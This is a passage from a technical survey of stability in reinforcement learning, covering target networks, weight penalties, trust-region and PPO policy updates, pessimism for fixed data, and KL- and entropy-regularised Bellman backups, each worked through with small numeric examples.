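Freezing the weight used in the target slows the growth in the two-state example but does not stop it. If the frozen weight is $\bar w$, the target for state 1 stays at $1.98\bar w$, and $w$ settles there. The learner then copies the new $w$ into $\bar w$, and the target rises again. With a refresh every 100 updates, $w$ grows by a factor of 1.98 per refresh, so it takes 14 refreshes, or 1,400 updates, to exceed the factor that the plain learner reached in 100 updates.

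Kang proves a general version of this. If the learner fits each frozen target completely before refreshing it, the method becomes value iteration with a regression after every backup. A target network therefore smooths learning but doesn't change the values that learning converges to, and if the regression and backup together magnify errors, the estimates may not converge.

Target networks still made soft divergence much less common on Atari. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared two versions of double Q-learning, which corrects the tendency to overestimate the value of the best-looking action. Soft divergence occurred in 33 per cent of runs when the target values came from the network being trained, and in about 10 per cent when they came from a frozen copy.

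*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) adds a penalty on the weights, changes how the copy is refreshed, and proves convergence. In its experiments the method converged on Baird's example even without the penalty, while standard off-policy methods failed even with a mild penalty. Baird's formula can fit any set of values, so a learner that fits each frozen target exactly performs ordinary value iteration, which converges. The two-state formula can't fit every set of values, because one state's value, $2w$, is always twice the other's, $w$.

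*Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2021) treats the target network as a hidden form of regularisation and proposes an explicit one instead. The learner bootstraps from its current network but is penalised for moving its estimates away from those of an older copy. In the two-state example, a penalty that pulls $w$ towards the old weight with strength 10 reduces the growth to 11 per cent per refresh but can't stop it, because the old estimate is wrong too.

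A more direct safeguard is truncation, which cuts off estimates beyond a fixed size. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning with linear function approximation as not yet fully understood, but reports that a version with a target network and truncation is provably stable. The number of samples it needs grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in the tabular case, but the guarantee holds only up to the approximation error, so stable estimates can still be far from the true values. For example, if the corridor learner that replays only the transition from cell 1 cuts off estimates above 100, $w$ stops at 90. Its estimates for cells 1 and 2 are then 90 and 100, while the true values are 65.61 and 72.9.

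### Weight penalties

A common form of regularisation adds a penalty of $\frac{\eta}{2}w^2$ to the learning problem, which pulls every weight towards zero. In the two-state example, when the learner trains only on state 1, the update becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.98 - \eta)\,w$$

The weight $w$ shrinks only if $\eta$ exceeds 0.98. A smaller coefficient slows the growth but does not stop it. With $\eta = 1$, $w$ converges to the correct value of 0.

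The penalty looks better here than it deserves to, because it pulls towards 0 and 0 happens to be the right answer. Suppose the rewards are −0.98 in state 1 and 0.02 in state 2. The true values are then 1 and 2, and $w = 1$ represents them exactly. If the learner still trains only on state 1, the point where its updates balance out is

$$w = \frac{0.98}{0.98 - \eta}$$

Without a penalty this is the correct answer, but the learner moves away from it after the slightest error. Every coefficient large enough to make the learner stable also makes this expression negative. With $\eta = 1$ the weight settles at −49, and with $\eta = 2$ at −0.96. A much larger coefficient brings the weight close to 0, but it stays negative. Predicting 0 for both states, without using any data, would give a smaller error.

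Penalising the absolute size of the weights doesn't avoid such problems. *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2012) reports that in a two-state MDP with off-policy data, one such method no longer has a unique solution once the discount factor exceeds 5/6.

### When no penalty is right

In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter (2022) argue that researchers have been too ready to treat weight penalties as harmless. A suitable penalty fixes the standard examples of the deadly triad, which can give this impression, so Manek and Kolter built new examples.

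Their main example has three states with true values of 1, 2.2 and 1.05 and a discount factor of 0.99. From every state, the process moves to the three states with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Two weights can represent the values almost perfectly. They call a solution vacuous if its total error is no smaller than that of guessing 0 for every state. They find a way of sampling the states that makes the solution vacuous whatever the penalty.

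Another way of sampling gives the three states 5, 5 and 90 per cent of the updates. Without a penalty, solving directly for the point where the updates balance gives nearly correct values. But as the penalty coefficient $\eta$ approaches 0.0634, the solution grows without limit. Working through the example with $\eta = 0.07$ gives estimates of about −14, −16 and −11. For every larger coefficient, all three estimates are still negative, so the solution stays vacuous.

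Manek and Kolter describe this as regularisation causing divergence, but that is true only of a learner that solves for the balance point directly. A learner that updates its weights step by step diverges in this example without a penalty and converges with any coefficient above 0.0634. Adding the same penalty to all the weights can never destabilise step-by-step linear TD learning if the steps are small, but it can make the learner converge to worse value estimates.

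In another of their examples, adding a penalty makes a working method fail. Emphatic TD removes the off-policy problem by giving more weight to states that the data under-represent, which in the two-state example would mean state 2. A variant called COF-PAC learns these corrections with a second TD model and uses penalties to ensure that both models converge. The example has three states, which supply 20, 20 and 60 per cent of the samples instead of the on-policy 25, 25 and 50. COF-PAC finds the correct values without a penalty, but a penalty of about 0.0002 on the second model distorts the corrections so much that the error in the values becomes unbounded. A separate penalty on the values can at best reduce the error to about that of guessing 0.

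Manek and Kolter also trained 100 small neural networks on a nine-state version. The penalty made the results more consistent between runs but less accurate. With some sampling methods, the networks did worse than guessing 0, with or without the penalty. With one method, the error rose as $\eta$ approached 0.001 and then fell.

They chose these examples to show what can go wrong, not how often it does, and a network with three hidden units is much smaller than those in practical systems. They still consider regularisation a reasonable method, and advise testing coefficients across several orders of magnitude. The best coefficient also depends on how often the learner samples each state. In some of their examples, the best coefficient for one way of sampling is useless or nearly useless for others. This is a problem when the learner's policy changes during training, because the data it collects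 changes too.

They also criticise convergence theorems that rely on penalties. In the three-state example, the error bound from *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* is about 2,000 times the error of guessing 0, though in a different example it is only 8 times that error.

### Layer normalisation

The penalty that a learner needs for stability depends on the size of its features. With one weight, the growth rate per unit of step size for a transition from $s$ to $s'$ is

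$$\gamma\,\phi(s)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)^2$$

In the two-state example this is $0.99 \times 1 \times 2 - 1 = 0.98$. If the next state's feature were 100 instead of 2, the value would be 98, so no fixed penalty is enough for every problem. But if no feature exceeds 1 in size, the expression can't exceed $\gamma^2/4$, which is about 0.245 for a discount factor of 0.99. A penalty coefficient above this bound then makes learning stable for any data, given small enough steps. The same bound holds for many weights if each state's feature vector has length at most 1.

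Layer normalisation imposes a similar limit inside a neural network. For each input, it rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, so they can't become arbitrarily large. Gallici and colleagues prove that a network with layer normalisation and a squared-weight penalty can learn by TD from off-policy data and converge without a target network or a store of past transitions. Their proof assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region, which by itself rules out unbounded growth, but they regard this assumption as a formality because the region can be as large as necessary.

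PQN is a regularised version of deep Q-learning that collects its data from many copies of the environment at once. It converged on Baird's example, while versions without regularisation did not. On Atari, it was competitive with Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, and trained up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN.

The growth rate also depends on how much the features of neighbouring states overlap, since updating one estimate then moves the other. According to *DR3* (Kumar and colleagues, 2022), bootstrapping itself can push a network towards giving similar features to the two sides of a Bellman backup. Adding a penalty against this similarity made several methods for learning from fixed data more stable and improved their results on Atari games and robot tasks. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) examines when an update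 shrinks the largest error across all states and actions, and uses this analysis to develop an algorithm that learned simulated control tasks stably without target networks.

A learner can converge and still have inaccurate value estimates, as Gallici and colleagues note. Suppose the features in the two-state example with rewards are 0.5 and 1, which respects the limit. Learning is then stable for every coefficient above 0.245, but if the learner trains only on state 1, both estimates still have the wrong sign. A neural network may avoid this because it can change its features, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

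## Policy updates that outrun their data

Value estimates can be bounded, and even correct on average, but still lead to a bad policy. A learner improves its policy by favouring the actions that look best in its data. This favours actions whose values it overestimates and can lead the learner to states where it has little data.

### Optimisation bias

Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and the learner estimates each one with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is 1.54 too high on average. This overestimate is 0.56 for two actions and 2.51 for a hundred. With 100 tries of each of the ten actions, it falls to 0.15. The overestimate is therefore largest when there are many actions and few tries of each.

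Peters and colleagues call the effect on a whole policy "optimisation bias". The policy may stop visiting states where the learner has tried only bad actions. Suppose a learner in the corridor has reached cell 5 twice and chosen Return both times. In its data, cell 5 is no better than cell 1 and takes four unrewarded steps to reach, so the updated policy stops going there. The learner then collects no data that could correct the mistake.

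In *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss*, van Hoof, Neumann and Peters explain why a policy update can cause a loss that is hard to undo. The learner keeps recent samples in memory, but what it learned from older ones is stored only in its current policy. An update that fits the recent samples better can erase that knowledge.

### Correct estimates on the wrong states

An update can also go wrong when every estimate is exact. The advantage of an action, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better it is to take that action once than to follow the policy $\pi$ straight away. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use advantages to compare an old policy $\pi$ with a new one $\pi'$. Their performance difference lemma is

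$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) = V^{\pi}(s_0) + \sum_{s} \frac{d^{\pi'}(s)}{1-\gamma} \sum_{a} \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of its discounted time that the new policy spends in state $s$. To prove it, add and subtract the old value of every state along the new policy's path. Each step then contributes its reward, plus the discounted old value of the next state, minus the old value of the current state. On average this is the advantage of the action taken, and the only term left over is the old value of the starting state.

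The lemma weights the old policy's advantages by how often the new policy visits each state. A learner that has run only the old policy has not measured those frequencies. The usual substitute is a surrogate objective that uses the old policy's visit frequencies.

Suppose the old policy in the corridor always chooses Return and starts in cell 1. Advancing once has an advantage of −2 in cells 1 to 4 and +8 in cell 5. If the new policy always advances, the lemma gives a gain of $-2 \times 3.44 + 8 \times 6.56 = 45.61$, which raises the value from 20 to the correct 65.61. But the old policy never leaves cell 1, so the surrogate predicts a loss of 2 at every step and a value of 0.

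Policy drift can also make the surrogate overestimate the new policy's value, even when the advantages are exact. Suppose Advance in cell 1 gave a reward of 5, so that its advantage was +3, and the update also changed the action in cell 2 to Jump, which leads to the pit. The old policy never visits cell 2, so that change doesn't affect the surrogate. The surrogate predicts a value of 50, but the agent receives 5 and then jumps into the pit.

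Taking small steps does not always prevent such problems. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which a learner adjusts a softmax policy by following the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. As the learner improves its policy in the first state, it visits the second less often, although it needs to learn there too. The share of its time spent in the second state falls from 20 per cent to as little as 0.00001 per cent, and the average reward plateaus for a very long time.

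### Relative entropy policy search

The KL limit of Peters and colleagues is part of their method, relative entropy policy search (REPS). Let $q(s,a)$ be the share of the data that comes from each state-action pair, and $p(s,a)$ the share of its time that the new policy will spend on that pair. REPS chooses $p$ to maximise the average reward $\sum p(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ under three constraints:

- the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is at most $\varepsilon$;
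- the new policy enters each state as often as it leaves it, as the transition probabilities require;
- the shares add up to 1.

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Write $\eta$ for the multiplier of the KL limit, $V(s)$ for that of the flow through state $s$, and $\lambda$ for that of the total. At the best $p$,

$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s) - \lambda - \eta - \eta \log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} = 0$$

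The first three terms form the Bellman error $\delta(s,a)$, the gap between the two sides of a Bellman backup. Solving for $p$ and conditioning on the state gives the new policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; q(s,a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

The multiplier $\eta$ acts as a temperature. The learner finds $\eta$ and $V$ by minimising a convex function that it can estimate from samples. The value function $V$ arises as the set of multipliers on the constraints that keep the flow through the states consistent.

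Without the KL limit, $\eta$ is zero and the condition becomes

$$V(s) = r(s,a) - \lambda + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

for the actions that the best policy uses. This is the classical Bellman equation for average reward, where $\lambda$ is the reward per step. The data distribution $q$ has disappeared. A planner with the true model doesn't need it, but a learner that solves this equation with estimates gives a guess from one sample the same authority as an average of a thousand.

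In an example update for a single state, the learner has tried one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Their estimated advantages, which replace the Bellman errors, are 0 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the weights are $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.74$, which normalise to new probabilities of about 55 and 45 per cent.

| Temperature | New probabilities | KL divergence from the data |
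|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% / 23% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 55% / 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 14% / 86% | 1.58 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% / 100% | 2.30 |

In practice the designer sets the limit, which determines the temperature. A limit of 0.41 gives the second row. If the advantage of 2 was only luck, the learner will still try the first action often enough to correct the estimate.

An action the learner never tried has a weight of zero at every temperature, so its probability stays at zero. The constraint that protects the learner from unsupported guesses therefore also prevents it from trying new actions. In the corridor, the best policy spends all its time advancing in cell 5. Its KL divergence from data gathered at random is $\log 32$, or 3.5. The divergence is 15 from the data of a learner that advances only 5 per cent of the time, and infinite from the data of one that always returns.

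The results of Peters and colleagues fit this picture. On the chain that the corridor is based on, REPS started from random policies, so its data included the reward of 10. Averaged over 150 runs, it did better than two policy-gradient methods whose settings the researchers had tuned. They also used REPS in simulated table tennis to choose between prepared strokes, with a reward of 1 for each successful hit. From an initial policy that succeeded about 24 per cent of the time, it could converge quickly to about 39 per cent, which they call premature convergence. With a better start it reached up to about 59 per cent, so the KL limit evidently did not make up for poor initial data.

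### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford had earlier proposed a simpler way to restrain an update, by mixing a little of the new policy into the old one. They start from the known result that, if the value estimates are off by at most $e$, acting greedily on them can lower the true value of a state by up to $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, an error of 1 can therefore lower that value by 18.

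Their conservative policy iteration finds a policy $\pi'$ that is roughly greedy and follows it only a fraction $\alpha$ of the time:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

Let $\bar{A}$ be the average advantage of the actions of $\pi'$ on the old policy's states, and $M$ the largest size of that average in any single state. The value from the chosen starting states then changes by at least

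$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The first term is the surrogate's prediction, and the second accounts for changes in how often the learner visits each state. When $\alpha$ is small enough, the first term dominates, so any $\pi'$ with a positive $\bar{A}$ can improve the policy, even if $\pi'$ chooses bad actions in some states.

The method also needs a reset distribution that covers the MDP. Suppose the corridor learner always returns and each run starts in a random cell. Advancing in cell 5 has an advantage of 8, but the learner spends only 2 per cent of its discounted time there, so $\bar{A}$ is 0.16. Kakade and Langford's formula for the step size then gives $\alpha = 0.00004$, so the learner advances in cell 5 once in 25,000 visits. The guaranteed gain is about 0.00003, whereas switching completely would gain 16. If every run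 starts in cell 1, no change has a positive $\bar{A}$ and the method stops at once, with a value of 20.

The number of rounds conservative policy iteration may need doesn't depend on the number of states, but the quality of the final policy depends on how well the reset distribution covers the states that an optimal policy visits. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the method has no version with function approximation that keeps its guarantee for every step, and approximation errors can corrupt policy updates even when the learner has the model or unlimited data.

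### Trust region policy optimisation

Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of randomised policies. If $L_{\pi}(\pi')$ is the surrogate's prediction of the new policy's value, then

$$V^{\pi'} \;\ge\; L_{\pi}(\pi') - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

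where $M$ is now the largest advantage, in absolute size, of any action in any state. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one, so an error requires at least two departures. If each step has a small probability $\alpha$ of a departure, the error is of order $\alpha^2$, and $\alpha^2$ is at most the KL divergence.

A learner that knows the advantages exactly and maximises the right-hand side at every update can never make its policy worse, but its steps are tiny. For a learner that chooses at random in the corridor and starts in cell 1, $C$ is about 2,850. The best permitted update moves the action probabilities from 0.5 to 0.502 and guarantees a gain of 0.02 on a value of 12.05. In cells 1 and 2 it moves them towards Return, the same wrong direction as the policy gradient. The bound doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, because a learner that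 already always returns from cell 1 can satisfy it by never changing.

The practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence, averaged over the states visited. With $\delta = 0.01$, the value Schulman and colleagues used in their robot experiments, an equal shift in every cell could take the probabilities from 0.5 to 0.57. This step is much more useful, but the proof of steady improvement no longer applies to it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that the averaged limit at least bounds how much worse an update can make the policy.

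Unlike REPS, TRPO limits only the action probabilities in each state. It also measures the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one, whereas REPS does the reverse. The bound holds in both directions, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but the choice of direction affects the limit on untried actions. TRPO's limit allows the learner to give 10 per cent probability to an action that previously had none, with a divergence of 0.105. The data contain no rewards for that action, so they give no reason to try it.

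In tests on three simulated robots that had to swim, hop and walk, TRPO learned every task. A version with a fixed penalty instead of a limit never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best penalty the researchers found. A fixed penalty can be too weak early in training and too strong later.

*Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) replaces the limit on KL divergence between successive policies with a different constraint, and claims that this still guarantees steady improvement.

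### Proximal policy optimisation

TRPO has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every update. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, replaces this with a change to the objective. For each sampled action, let $k$ be its new probability divided by its old one, and $\hat{A}$ its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

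$$\min\left(k\hat{A},\;\; \mathrm{clip}(k,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where "clip" cuts $k$ off at the two limits and $c$ is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only until $k$ reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the learner still has a reason to correct it.

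In the example with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the learner gains nothing by raising the second action's probability above 12 per cent in one round. If that probability grows by a fifth each round, it takes nine rounds to pass 50 per cent, or 35 rounds if it starts at 0.1 per cent.

Schulman and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the best result on that task:

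| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82 or 0.70 |
| KL penalty, weight adjusted during training | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| KL penalty, fixed weight | 0.62 to 0.72 |

The negative score comes from one task, on which the unrestricted learner ended up much worse than random. This is strong evidence that some kind of limit is needed, but only under the conditions of the test, where both PPO and the version without a limit made many passes over each batch of data. A plain policy-gradient method takes one small step per batch and then collects new data, which restrains it in another way. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) point out that such small steps make policy-gradient methods slow to converge and require many samples. A learner needs an explicit limit mainly when it reuses its data.

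### When clipping fails

Clipping removes an incentive to move the policy further from the one that collected the data, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO for a long time on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, using the standard networks and settings. They varied the number of passes over each batch, with five runs per setting. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. More passes made the collapse happen sooner, but it also happened with fewer passes if training continued long enough.

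They traced the collapse to the last hidden layer of the policy network. They measured how many independent directions were needed to account for 99 per cent of the variation in its activations, which they call the feature rank. As training continued, the inputs to this layer grew, and the rank fell in five of the six games. In a full collapse nearly all the neurons became inactive, so the network gave the same, almost uniform action probabilities in every state. In the game they examined most closely, the value network wasn't the cause, because its own rank was still high when the policy collapsed.

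A collapsed policy is highly random, so checking for low randomness will not detect the collapse. The learner could not recover by collecting more data, because the network had also lost much of its ability to learn new outputs.

Around the collapse, probability ratios fell far below PPO's lower limit. Earlier studies had already found ratios outside the limits, and Moalla and colleagues use a small example to explain why this should get worse as the rank falls. In the example, only one neuron is still active, and it outputs 1 in one state and 2 in another. The same action is good in both states and starts with a probability of 0.5, so clipping should hold it at 0.6. The second state reaches 0.6 first, while the first state is still at 0.55. PPO then stops using the samples from the second state, but the samples from the first keep raising the shared weight until the first state also reaches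 0.6. By then the probability in the second state is 0.69, and the clipped objective does not bring it back down because it is flat above 0.6. If the neuron's output in the second state were 10 instead of 2, the probability there would reach 0.98.

The limit in each state works only if updates for other states barely change the policy in that state. This is true of a tabular policy and roughly true of a network with varied features. In the experiments, the ratios had no clear relation to the feature rank while the rank was high, and fell well below the limit only when the rank was very low. Poor features therefore explain the failure near a collapse, but not every case in which PPO exceeds its limits.

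Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on changes in the inputs to the network's hidden layers during each update. Even without tuning its weight, the penalty prevented collapse in the two games they describe in detail and brought the ratios closer to the limits. Other remedies were less reliable. Sharing layers between the policy and value networks helped in games with frequent rewards but hurt in one where rewards are rare. Changes to the optimiser improved the features but didn't prevent collapse.

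The networks in these experiments were small and had no layer normalisation or weight penalty, so the results may not hold for networks that have them. Some researchers remain dissatisfied with clipping, though. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing it from the training of language models, which can also collapse.

### Learning from fixed data

PPO can correct some of its errors with the next batch, but a learner with a fixed dataset gets no new data. If it overestimates the value of an action that is rare in the dataset, it cannot discover the error by trying the action, and bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states.

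The learner whose data stop at cell 3 has to guess the value of cell 4. Reaching cell 4 from cell 1 takes three unrewarded Advances, and always returning is worth 20, so the learner will go there if its guess is above $20/0.9^3 = 27.4$. This is a good choice in the corridor, but elsewhere the same guess could lead the learner into a trap.

The usual remedy is pessimism, the reverse of the optimism in R-MAX and UCRL2. The learner values each action at the low end of the range consistent with the data. Suppose one action averaged 1.0 over 100 tries, another gave 2.5 on its only try, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so a pessimistic learner chooses the first. An optimistic learner would add two standard errors, get 1.2 and 4.5, and choose the second. Optimism makes sense when the learner can collect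 more data, because it will soon discover whether the 2.5 was luck.

Pessimism comes with a simple guarantee. Suppose the learner has a lower bound $\underline{V}(\pi)$ on the value of every policy, and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest bound. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \underline{V}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \underline{V}(\pi) \;=\; V(\pi) - \left[V(\pi) - \underline{V}(\pi)\right]$$

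The learner therefore falls short of $\pi$ by at most the gap in brackets, which is small if the data cover what $\pi$ does. The data need to cover only one good policy. If the learner knows that the corridor is deterministic and that rewards are never negative, one recorded walk to cell 5 with one Advance there is enough for it to find the optimal policy. If the records stop at cell 3, a pessimistic learner values cell 4 at 0 and always returns. It earns 20 instead of 65.61, and no method could do better without guessing.

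Schulman and colleagues also call PPO's objective a "pessimistic bound", but they mean that it is a lower bound on the surrogate objective for the current batch. It does not account for how few samples support each estimate. REPS comes closer to pessimism on fixed data, since it gives no probability to actions missing from the data. Many methods for fixed data similarly penalise the distance between the new policy and the one that gathered the data, either in the policy update or in the Bellman backup.

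## Entropy and KL regularisation in the Bellman equation

A penalty in the policy update restrains only the next policy, but one inside the Bellman backup also applies at every future step, so it changes the values and therefore which policy is optimal.

### The regularised objective

In a regularised MDP, the agent pays at every step for the distance between its policy and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

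$$V^{\pi}_{\tau}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big( r(s_t,a_t) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to reward. If the reference policy is uniform over $A$ actions, the KL divergence equals $\log A$ minus the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which measures how random its choices are. Penalising divergence from a uniform policy is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, apart from a constant $\tau \log A$ per step that does not affect any decision.

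Suppose the agent knows the Q-values in a state and has to choose action probabilities $p$. Let $Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}$ and $p^{*}(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}/Z$. Solving the definition of $p^{*}$ for $Q(a)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\sum_a p(a)Q(a) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tau \log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^{*})$$

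Since a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is the softmax policy $p^{*}$, and its value is $\tau \log Z$. This turns the Bellman optimality equation into

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

The log-sum-exp, a smoother function, replaces the maximum. With an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ drops out of the sum, and the result lies between the largest Q-value and that value plus $\tau \log A$. For two actions with Q-values of 20 and 18 and a temperature of 1, the softmax probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent and the log-sum-exp is 20.13.

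Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derive the same backup for average reward by optimising over the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. If the penalty applies only to the action probabilities within each state, the multipliers of the flow constraints satisfy one log-sum-exp equation per state. A penalty on the joint distribution of states and actions, as in REPS, replaces these equations with a single log-sum-exp over all state-action pairs.

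### Why the backup still contracts

Two properties of the log-sum-exp are enough to show that value iteration still works: raising a Q-value never lowers its output, and adding a constant to all the Q-values adds the same constant to its output. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) lists both properties for a general class of regularisers.

Because of these properties, the log-sum-exp, like the maximum, can't enlarge the largest difference between two tables of values, so the argument for ordinary value iteration still applies. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, whatever the temperature. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) states this bound for any bounded, strongly convex regulariser.

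Regularising the policy therefore preserves a guarantee that the ordinary backup already had, but doesn't restore that guarantee where function approximation has broken it. In the two-state example of value divergence, each state has only one action, so the entropy is always zero and the weight still grows by 9.8 per cent per update.

### Three different penalties

The same formulas describe three methods, depending on the reference policy. Let $Q_k$ be the learner's Q-values in round $k$:

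| Penalty | Policy in round $k$ is proportional to | Final policy if the values are exact |
|---|---|---|
| Too little entropy | $e^{Q_k/\tau}$ | Somewhat random |
| KL to a fixed reference | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{Q_k/\tau}$ | A compromise with the reference |
| KL to the previous policy | $\pi_0\, e^{(Q_1 + \cdots + Q_k)/\tau}$ | An unregularised optimum |

A fixed reference can pull the final policy far from the best one. Suppose the reference in the corridor advances 5 per cent of the time. A policy that always advances then incurs a penalty of $\tau \log 20$, or about $3\tau$, at every step, including those in cell 5. At a temperature of 1, the regularised optimum still advances from cell 1 in 81 per cent of cases. At a temperature of 2, the penalty cancels about 6 of the reward of 10 in cell 5, and the regularised optimum advances from cell 1 only 2 per cent of the time, less often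 than the reference.

In return, a fixed reference policy can make the learning problem easier. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) compares the temperature to an action gap, the margin by which the best action's value exceeds the others', because either can make learning from linear features tractable. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims logarithmic regret for an objective that includes the KL penalty. The result assumes a function class rich enough to represent the true Q-values and their backups.

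Regularisation also partly protects a policy against errors in the reward. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the regularised value of a policy equals its ordinary value under the worst rewards in a certain set around the given ones. With a uniform reference, two actions and a temperature of 1, the set includes cuts of up to 0.69 in the reward of the chosen action. This would cover a true reward of 9.31 in cell 5 when the table lists 10, but not a table that rewards the wrong cell.

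The penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy shrinks as the policy converges, because successive policies become more alike. It can slow learning, but when the values are exact, it doesn't change what the learner converges to.

### Averaging out the errors

The main advantage of penalising distance from the previous policy is that the learner acts on all its estimates so far, through the sum $Q_1 + \cdots + Q_k$ in the table, while storing only its current policy. A greedy learner acts only on its latest estimates.

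Suppose one action is better than another by 0.5, and each round's estimate of the difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A greedy learner picks the worse action in 31 per cent of rounds, however long it runs. After 100 rounds, the error in the average of the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the chance that the average ranks the worse action higher is about 3 in 10 million.

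Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, prove a bound of this kind for value iteration with errors. The loss of the final policy depends on an average of the errors instead of their accumulation. It also grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas earlier bounds grew with the square. With a discount factor of 0.99, this means multiplying an error by a factor on the order of 100 instead of 10,000. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the method, unlike standard approximate dynamic programming, converges when the errors are independent and average to zero.

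Both conditions matter. If every round overestimates the worse action by 0.6, the average does too, and the learner settles on that action. Errors in practice are also correlated, because successive Q-functions train on overlapping data and each starts from the previous one. *StaQ* (2025) tested whether such errors still partly cancel, using small control tasks such as Pendulum and MountainCar, where software can compute exact Q-values. As training went on, the weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest error. This is encouraging, but these tasks are far simpler than most uses of deep reinforcement learning.

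### The minimax rate with a simulator

Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, turn the averaging into a bound on the number of samples. Their method, mirror descent value iteration, combines a KL penalty to the previous policy with an entropy bonus. If the KL term has weight $\tau$ and the entropy term has weight $\kappa$, estimates lose influence by a factor $\alpha = \tau/(\tau+\kappa)$ per round. The version that they analyse works as follows:

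1. For every state-action pair, draw some next states from the simulator and average their current values to get a new Q estimate.
2. Add this estimate to $\alpha$ times the running sum of the earlier ones.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest running sum.
4. Set the state's value to this highest sum minus $\alpha$ times the highest sum from the round before, and go back to step 1.

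With a discount factor of 0.9, one of their theorems sets $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the learner averages over roughly the last hundred rounds. If the errors were independent and equally large, the error in the weighted average would be about 7 per cent of the error in a single round.

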